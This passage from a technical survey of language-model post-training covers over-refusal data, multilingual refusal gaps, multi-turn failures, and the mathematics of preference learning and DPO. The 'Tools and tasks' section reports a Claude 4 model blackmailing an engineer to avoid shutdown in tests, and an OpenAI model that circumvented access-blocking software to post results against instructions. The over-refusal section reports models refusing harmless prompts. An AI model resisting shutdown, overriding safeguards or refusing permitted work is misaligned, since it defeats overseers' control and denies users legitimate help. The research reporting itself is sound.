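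The experiment shows that a model can succeed on its training prompts and fail completely on others, even when the questions are identical. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers built the trade-off into the model. None of the 20 policies answers under all six labels. A policy that did would have earned as much reward as ADF, and by the researchers' own analysis, training would then have favoured whichever of the two was more probable at the start. An ordinary model presumably starts out much more inclined to treat the same question alike under any label. Barzdukas and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which seems right.

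### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It follows quite directly from the choice of safety prompts. If the safety data contains only harmful requests with refusals, a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly. Adding ordinary harmless requests, such as for recipes or summaries, rules out that model, but not one that refuses whenever someone mentions killing or explosives. Only harmless requests that use the same words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, can distinguish this crude rule from the intended one.

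*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures refusals with XSTest, a test for over-refusal that has 250 safe prompts resembling unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A model has to do well on both sets, because it could get a perfect score on the unsafe prompts by refusing everything.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models only on harmful Arabic prompts paired with refusals. Within 10 training steps, three models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts, and the other two did so within 30. The researchers then added harmless prompts with helpful responses to the training data and, for each model, selected the version that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing about 90% of harmful ones. They tested on 12,077 human-written prompts.

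| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before | After | Harmful prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 16.5% | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% | 14.0% | 74.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 79.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% | 22.6% | 71.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

Harmless examples prevented the collapse, but over-refusal still roughly doubled in the last three models, even though 95% of their training examples were harmless. This fits the argument about vocabulary, because the added prompts came from a general instruction dataset and were not look-alikes. The result doesn't prove the argument, since the researchers never tried look-alikes for comparison. Differences of a few points mean little, because the refusal labels came from an automatic judge that agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time.

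A further round of preference training used a sharper contrast, with pairs that ranked a helpful answer above a refusal for harmless prompts and a refusal above compliance for harmful ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18.6% to 13.7%, but refusals of harmful prompts also fell by about three points. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell in ALLaM and the smaller Qwen, but rose in Llama from 22.0% to 31.3%. Contrasting data therefore helps some models and not others, so a developer has to measure both rates after each change.

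The responses matter as well as the prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety data whose responses state a refusal with data whose responses only explain what is wrong with the request. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless prompts at every safety dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. Models presumably learn to associate a stock refusal with a trigger word more easily than an explanation, which has to refer to what the user is asking for.

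The largest commercial systems still over-refuse, although their training prompts are only one possible cause. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 18 frontier models on biology prompts at several levels of risk. One policy change, meant to be stricter, increased refusals of harmless prompts without improving the system's detection of prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Refusals by Anthropic's models clustered in a few standard templates, and *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to how users reach the model rather than to the model's parameters. Some of these refusals may therefore come from filters around the model, which better training prompts would not change.

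### Languages and scripts

InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Refusals are also less reliable in forms of language missing from the training data. Zbib and colleagues used harmful training prompts translated from an English dataset into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. This safety data contained no Arabizi, the informal Arabic that many people type in Latin letters.

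Fine-tuning raised every model's refusal rate on harmful prompts in Arabizi, but only by 5 to 13 points. No model reached 90%, and three stayed below 55%. The larger Qwen model went from 30% to 43%. Llama refused 89% of the harmful prompts but also 57% of the harmless ones, so its high refusal rate is weak evidence that it understood the prompts.

The Arabizi test is less reliable than the main one. The researchers produced the prompts by converting standard Arabic, and reviewers found 8 of a sample of 30 unnatural or wrong in meaning. The judge's accuracy also fell to 77.5%. Those problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because one model refuses nine in ten harmful requests in one script and fewer than half in another. Zbib and colleagues rightly do not blame the training data alone, because they did not train a model on native Arabizi prompts for comparison.

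### Long conversations

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reproduced this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal one per turn. By the last turn the model has the same information as it would from a single prompt, so any drop in performance comes from how the information arrived. Performance fell by 39% on average across fifteen models, according to Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) in *Found in Conversation*.

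The models guess at missing details, answer in full too early, and then rely on that answer when the real details arrive. Chen and colleagues trace this behavior to ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards the very next response. Training mainly on complete requests does little to teach a model to wait for missing details.

The model's earlier replies cause some of the loss in accuracy. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting those replies from the conversation partly restores accuracy. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model assumes, rather than to a lack of ability. This is compatible with a shortage of suitable training conversations, since a model can learn from such conversations what an incomplete message usually means.

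Chen and colleagues tested the remedy on five fairly small open models. They split school mathematics problems into conversations and trained the models to ask for missing information or wait. In a second stage, each model carried on a conversation and learned to match the probabilities that its original version assigned to the answer when it saw all the details at once. This table gives the share of problems solved:

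| Model | All details in one prompt | Details spread over turns | Spread over turns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

Training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, whereas telling the models to wait, without training, hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Imitating example conversations raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama only from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage produced the rest of the gain. The test covers only about 100 problems and a user who never changes their mind, and the smallest model lost nearly eight points on complete prompts. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the models lacked the ability.

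In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when they presented the possible answers to clinical questions one after another instead of all together. Across 17 models, this reduced accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average, and by as much as 65% in some models. Models that at first declined to choose an answer switched to wrong suggestions about as readily as to right ones.

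Newer evidence suggests that none of this is inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most of them still did worse when the question was split across several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

### Tools and tasks that last for hours

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an unintended gap in prompt coverage. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the prompts for teaching harmless behaviour were chats without tools. In fictional test scenarios where the model could act on its own, Claude 4 sometimes did serious harm, including blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

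The researchers concluded that the safety prompts had not covered such situations, and that the model fell back on what pretraining text, including science fiction, suggests an AI would do. They rejected the explanation that training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, mainly because it became rarer during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without any of their new data.

One remedy was to add descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to the existing chat prompts without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the request, but harmful behaviour in the test scenarios still declined faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they present the experiment. The more cautious wording is more reliable. They changed the tools and the instructions together,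 so it is unclear which of them helped. Anthropic later found further concerning behaviour in new simulated deployments, after making substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

Tasks that run for hours are also difficult because a model has to keep following instructions it received long before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work autonomously for very long periods and used internally. OpenAI had asked it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on required submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to block outside access, then submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

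OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this one. The company's existing tests had missed them, partly because those tests suited models that work for shorter periods. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long stretches of work, and that training to improve this kept the model aligned for longer. The company gives no figures and also introduced monitoring and other safeguards, so the size of the training effect is unknown. Greater persistence also contributed as much to the GitHub incident as missing prompts did. The evidence that short tests miss long-task failures is stronger than the evidence about which training prompts would prevent them.

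### Prompts that age

A sample of prompts that is typical when a developer collects it can be untypical by the time the model is in use. The researchers who varied the share of Arena data also tracked how the site's prompts changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

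Some changes in prompts are temporary. The share of prompts in Chinese was between 5% and 7% in 2023, rose to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back at 6.2% by January 2025. A developer who refreshed the data only in March 2024 would have prepared for a share of Chinese prompts that did not last.

Even a model that is repeatedly trained on recent prompts can fail on newer ones. Barzdukas and colleagues built a second model to show how. It contained policies that answer questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse anything later. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout because no policy in the mixture answered them. The example is useful mainly as a reminder to test an updated model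 on prompts newer than its latest training data.

### Checking a training mix against use

Developers can check their training prompts the way Hicke and Tomlinson compared Copilot with WildChat. They use the same classifier to sort the prompts and a sample of real conversations into categories, then compare the shares. By the end of the study period, a training mix copied from WildChat would have had about a third of the factual lookups that Copilot's users needed and more than four times the requests for text.

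The comparison with actual use should cover language, number of turns, length and the presence of tools as well as topic, because a mix can match use on every topic and still consist entirely of single English messages. A sample of 1,000 conversations is enough to check common kinds of request but not rare ones. A kind that makes up 1% of use will appear about 10 times in such a sample, but chance could make that 4 or 16.

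A mismatch between training prompts and real use isn't always a mistake. In the training recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* reports, Python problems alone make up about 9% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, a larger share than all coding had in the sample of English WildChat conversations. A developer may reasonably want more code than that sample contains, because programming is difficult and a program can check the results. Dangerous requests, which are rare in use, also deserve more than their share of examples. Comparing training prompts with real use is most valuable for finding kinds of request that have almost no examples even though nobody decided to leave them out.

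### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

A broad set of prompts does not help if the training signal is poor. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026) by giving each response a random score between 0 and 1. This reward averages one half whatever the model does, so it favours no response in the long run. Over a finite number of steps, though, the high and low scores do not cancel out exactly, so training still changes the model.

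The researchers trained Olmo 3 with random rewards on two sets of prompts. One was a broad set of 10,000 from the model's own reinforcement-learning data, and the other consisted of 100 mathematics problems. With the broad set, the supervised fine-tuned version collapsed after about 400 steps on every test they tracked, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. With the narrow set, the damage stayed mostly within mathematics:

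| Test | Before | After about 400 steps on the narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86% | about 32% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | about 65% | 62% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | about 79% | 77% |

Random rewards on 100 mathematics problems improved the scores of a mathematics model from the Qwen family, as an earlier study had found. On 10,000 WildChat prompts, the model gained very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

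Clay and colleagues attribute both results to which responses were already probable before training. The model produces these responses most often, so they receive most of the random rewards, and training repeatedly on a few prompts makes them even more probable. This improves the model if those responses are usually right, as they seem to have been for Qwen, and otherwise makes it worse. On a broad set of prompts, random rewards reinforce many different responses, and the model's probabilities spread out until it loses its skills.

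The prompts determined where training had an effect, and random rewards did wider damage when the prompts were more varied. The comparison is flawed, however, because the broad sets were also 100 times larger, and each narrow prompt was repeated far more often. Training on 100 varied prompts, or on 10,000 mathematics problems, would show whether the damage depends on variety or on repetition. A reward model that is close to guessing on unfamiliar prompts might have a similar effect to random rewards.

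### When training carries over to rare prompts

There is also good evidence that fine-tuning often improves responses to prompts that the training data hardly covered, such as InstructGPT's French and code prompts. Chen and colleagues found something similar with conversations. After training on mathematics, their models needed only 96 to 201 further examples to write database queries and 45 to 67 to call software tools. When details were spread over several turns, the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 31% to 62% on the queries and from 45% to 85% on the tool calls. The further examples covered only the final answer, so the habit of waiting for details had carried over from mathematics.

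Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action in scenarios very similar to the tests in which it had misbehaved. The rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then tried ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these chats brought as much improvement as 85 million tokens of their best data resembling the tests, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

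The advice prompts alone did not achieve this. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before. Responses that explained why an action was right generalised better than examples of the right action, though good behaviour in one context can also mislead a model in another.

Transfer seems most likely when pretraining has already given the model the skill and fine-tuning teaches a general way to use it, such as following the instruction, waiting for missing details or weighing the reasons for an action. It is less reliable when the model can tie the lesson to a surface feature of the training prompts, as with the labels in the conditional-policies experiment, or when the new prompts look very different, such as those in Arabizi. Task-specific requirements need their own examples. The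 tool-calling test accepts only a strict format, and two of the models often got it wrong even when a single prompt gave them every detail. A few dozen examples corrected this, and both models then scored higher over several turns than they originally had with a single complete prompt.

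## How preference judgements become a reward

Besides a good set of prompts, developers need a way to decide which responses training should reinforce. For sums and programs, they can check whether a response is correct. For essays, summaries and advice, they usually start with people's comparisons of responses, then use mathematics to convert these into a number that a training program can maximise.

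### Why developers ask for comparisons

Many people who could not write a good speech can tell which of two speeches is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this difference, for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as moving a simulated robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because comparisons were easier for people in some domains and just as useful for training.

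Another weakness of demonstrations is that they show what to do but not what to avoid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. The loss also pulls the model towards every demonstration, including poor ones.

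"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes models trained to summarise Reddit posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated the posters, the figure was 43%. A larger model trained on comparisons did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Comparisons can reward a summary that is better than any in the training data, whereas imitation does little to make a model better than the people it imitates.

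Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, later used the same kind of data to test what the rejected summaries contribute. Imitating only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve their starting model. Training on both preferred and rejected summaries produced a model whose summaries GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones about 61% of the time. Imitation alone may have helped little partly because a model much like the starting model had written the summaries, so the preferred ones contained little that was new to imitate.

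### From a share of votes to a reward gap

The usual link between votes and rewards is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

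where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Solving for the difference gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln[ P / (1 − P) ]

so the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split means a gap of zero. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A player who scores 75% against another is about 190 Elo points ahead.

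Only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding 5 to all of those rewards would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. OpenAI therefore shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average, a convention that doesn't affect the rankings.

The model makes the strong assumption that one scale explains all the votes. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the reward gaps add up to 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. Real annotators' votes may not match this prediction. They might judge the first two pairs on accuracy and the last on tone, and a majority could even prefer C to A, creating a cycle that no set of rewards can represent.

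The formula also predicts that almost everyone will agree when one response is much better than another, but people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The predicted share choosing the better response then never goes above 95%, and a 75% majority corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25, instead of 1.10.

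### Training the reward model

To build a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the summarising model they had already fine-tuned and added a layer that outputs a single number for a post and a complete summary. They then trained it on comparisons. If y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one, the loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose that many annotators judge one pair and 75% of them choose A. The average loss then depends on the gap the reward model assigns:

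| Reward gap in favour of A | Predicted share for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.65 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the actual one, so the size of the reward gap depends on how much annotators disagree. If they all chose A, widening the gap would always lower the loss. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs that people said they could not compare.

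Developers see only a sample of votes, and a small sample leaves the gap very uncertain. In this table 75% of the sample prefers A in both rows, and the intervals are the usual 95% ones:

| Judgements of the pair | Plausible share for A | Plausible reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% to 94% | 0.24 to 2.75 |
| 2,000 | 73% to 77% | 1.00 to 1.20 |

Collecting a hundred times as many judgements makes the interval for the share ten times narrower. The table uses a textbook formula that is crude for small samples. A better formula gives 53% to 89% for the 20 judgements, or a gap between about 0.12 and 2.07, so the size of the gap is still very uncertain.

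### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a reward model in place, reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. For each response that the policy writes, the training program computes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

and the average of the last term, without β, is the KL divergence of the policy π from the starting model π₀. A response that the policy has made nine times as likely as it was at the start costs β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one type of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

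This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). The number Z(x) is the sum of all these products, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

and substituting this for the reward turns the objective for the prompt x into

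β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π\*(· | x))

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. R(x, y) is then the same for every response, because the policy has made the better responses more likely until the penalty exactly cancels their extra reward.

Take a starting model that writes A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of A. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and B's stays at 0.8. Their sum is 1.4, so A's new probability is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%. A smaller β gives a much stronger effect:

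| β | A's odds against B are multiplied by | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.99% |

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 is smaller than any value in the table. At such values the ideal policy writes A almost every time, although one annotator in four preferred B. Training on this objective moves the policy toward that result, though a policy trained for a limited time may stop well short of it.

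Errors in the reward grow in the same way. With β = 0.5, a policy trained on the gap estimated from 20 judgements could write A between 29% and 98% of the time. With 2,000 judgements, the range is 65% to 73%. Developers therefore need more precise rewards for strong optimisation, or they have to accept a larger β and a smaller improvement.

Multiplication also means that the starting model matters a lot. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. A response with a probability of one in a million rises only to about nine in a million if β is 0.5 and its reward is 1.10 higher than the alternatives' reward. Preference training mostly reweights responses the model could already produce, so supervised fine-tuning has to make good responses reasonably likely first.

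The solution cannot be computed directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. PPO avoids computing this sum by working from samples.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that developers can avoid the sum altogether. The proof above expresses the reward in terms of the policy, with an extra term β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and since Z(x) depends on nothing but the prompt, it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

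L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Minimising it is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the example with β = 1, A went from 20% to 43% and B from 80% to 57%, so log(π/π₀) is about 0.76 for A and −0.34 for B. The difference, 1.10, is the reward gap encoded in the policy, and σ(1.10) is 75%, the share of annotators who preferred A.

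Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step depends on how probable the wrong order is under the policy's implied rewards. This probability is one half at the start, when the two responses have equal implied rewards, and falls to about 1% once the preferred response's reward is 4.6 higher. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

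DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The largest model had only 6 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show which method suits large assistants better.

The two methods have the same ideal solution, but a finite dataset can lead them to different policies. PPO can learn from new responses, even to prompts without human comparisons, whereas standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs. DPO's derivation also assumes that the starting model generated those pairs. When the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

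### How a reward model pools judgements across prompts

Hardly any developer can pay for even 20 judgements of the same pair of responses, let alone 2,000. Preference data still works because the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a judgement about one response also affects the scores of others.

A toy reward model with one parameter, w, gives each response a reward of −w times the number of made-up facts it contains. Annotators see 2,000 different prompts, each with one pair of responses, and in every pair one response contains exactly one more made-up fact than the other. Each pair gets one vote, and 75% of the votes go to the more accurate response. The best estimate of w is then 1.10, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.20, the same as if 2,000 people had judged a single pair. The model can now score pairs that nobody has judged. Real reward models have billions of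 parameters, and nobody chooses the features they use, but they benefit from pooling votes across prompts for the same reason.

Pooling assumes that people value the same things on new prompts as they did on the training prompts. If a user asks for a fairy tale, the toy model subtracts 1.10 for every invented castle, and a training set without fiction has no comparisons to correct this mistake. The reward model may also learn the wrong feature when two features always occur together. If the more accurate response was also the longer one in every pair, the votes cannot show whether people cared about accuracy or length. A preference for agreeable answers can likewise generalise into sycophancy on prompts of every kind.

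*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the preference objective as a proxy built from a finite number of comparisons, and notes that optimising it can expose gaps in their coverage. How large the loss is on unfamiliar prompts is harder to establish. Rafailov and colleagues gave their Reddit-trained models news articles to summarise:

| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
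|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% |

The drop looks severe, but the win rates compare the models with each dataset's own reference summaries, so the baseline changed too. Stiennon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with the same collection of news articles. When they compared summaries of similar length, their Reddit-trained model nearly matched one trained on news summaries. They also report that their reward model generalised to new datasets. Summarising forum posts and summarising news articles are closely related tasks, so neither result is much evidence of how a reward model would handle legal or medical questions if it had not been trained on them.

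### Which comparisons carry information

Asking an annotator to rank several responses is cheaper than asking for separate comparisons. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking gives at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could provide.

When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response could appear in as many as eight comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each response only once.

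A prompt is hardly worth annotating if all the responses to it are about equally good, because the votes are close to coin tosses and the updates they cause mostly cancel out. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how much the predicted vote varies between pairs of responses to one prompt. They prove that in DPO the size of the training update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. If the predicted vote is split 45 to 55 for every pair, the variance is 0.0025. If every split is 10 to 90, the variance is 0.16, which is 64 times as high, so the limit on the update is four times as high.

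They also report that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The proof gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that a high-variance prompt is useful. Developers also need a reward model to estimate the variance before collecting new judgements. Smaller reward models also worked, which makes the method more practical.

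Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

### Fresh and stale comparisons

Comparisons also become less useful as the model improves. Suppose an early version often made up facts, and annotators penalised it for that. A later version rarely makes up facts but leaves out important warnings. The old comparisons train it to avoid an error it now rarely makes, and they contain little information about missing warnings.

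*StalePO* (2026) describes how preference data goes stale in machine translation, where professional translators correct a system's output and the corrected text serves as the preferred response. A company that translates millions of segments a month cannot pay for new corrections every time it replaces the model. The paper calls preference data stale when, in a sizeable share of examples, the preferred text is better than the current model's output in a few respects but worse in most. Translators edit the old model's output instead of translating from scratch, so its wording and sentence patterns remain in the corrections. Training that raises the probability of such texts can make the current model worse.

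*CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on preference pairs made from responses written by a different, smaller model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points, and often barely changed or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses improved the results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. That is plausible, but replacing a 9-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one probably changes the quality too.

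Responses from the current policy are called on-policy. According to a survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), comparing these responses can reveal ranking errors that a fixed dataset hides, but the comparisons are limited to what the model produces. Annotators can't prefer a good answer that the model never writes. Stiennon and colleagues hedged against this by showing people a mix of summaries from the current policy, the starting model, the original posters and other baselines.

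Collecting new preference data during training is useful but not essential. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from supervised fine-tuned models, and only some were of responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved results and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues still sent contractors large batches and retrained between them. They made this change, and supervised contractors more closely, to improve the quality of the judgements. Frequent small rounds leave less time to check that quality.

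### The coverage result of January 2026

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much fresh comparisons can save by analysing two ways of using DPO. In the offline version, the starting model writes all the responses and annotators judge them once. In the on-policy version, the developer collects one batch, updates the model, has the updated model write the next batch, and repeats.

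The result depends on a coverage number C. It is large when the starting model rarely writes the kinds of response that the ideal policy writes often, and equals 1 when the two match. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, the number of comparisons required grows roughly as follows:

- Offline: C / ε²
- On-policy: 1 / ε² or C · ln(1/ε), whichever is larger

If C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the offline formula gives 10 million and the on-policy formula gives 10,000. These figures leave out constants and a factor for the size of the rewards, so they illustrate the difference but do not predict an annotation budget.

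Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons that offline training needs, because even the last refinements have to come from a model that seldom writes informative responses. On-policy training needs about C comparisons in each round, but every update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Both methods still need enough comparisons at the start, and the guarantee does not apply if the first batch is much smaller than C.

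The proof makes several assumptions:

- People's votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no other errors or biases.
- The policy has a simple form, in which training adjusts only the weights of a fixed list of features, and some setting of these weights gives the ideal policy.
- Each batch is large enough, and annotators are available for every round.

Real language models change their features during training, and real annotators make mistakes. The offline figure is also a worst case, since some problems are this hard for every offline method, but an ordinary dataset may be much easier to learn from. The advantage comes from coverage, not from freshness itself. In the same idealised setting, Kim and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of on-policy responses and responses from a carefully designed fixed source needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on C.

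They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts. The table gives its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the test AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

The final advantage is about four points, though the offline model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA. A reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human judgements, which cost more and take longer to collect.

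Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Reddit summaries, where the offline model stopped improving early and then got worse. Each on-policy round produced new labelled pairs for every prompt, while the offline run trained on the first round's pairs five times. The on-policy model saw five times as many different comparisons, so some of its advantage may have come from having more data. A comparison with equal numbers of labelled pairs would separate the effect of more data from the effect of on-policy training.

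## What goes wrong when judgements are few, noisy or biased

Some of the responses that a reward model scores highest are good, and others score highly only because the model overrates them. Collecting more judgements reduces this error but does not correct mistakes that the annotators share.

### Over-optimisation

In best-of-n sampling, a developer has a model write n responses to a prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. That response will tend to be both good and overrated. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, unrelated to quality and as variable as quality itself, quality keeps rising with the score, but by only half a point on average for each extra point of score.

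In practice, the quality of responses often rises, levels off and then falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that simple random error of this kind cannot produce the fall. The reward model must overrate some responses by much more than such error would, and strong optimisation steers the language model towards them.

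Measuring the fall with human judges would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a model stand in for people. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

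- Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

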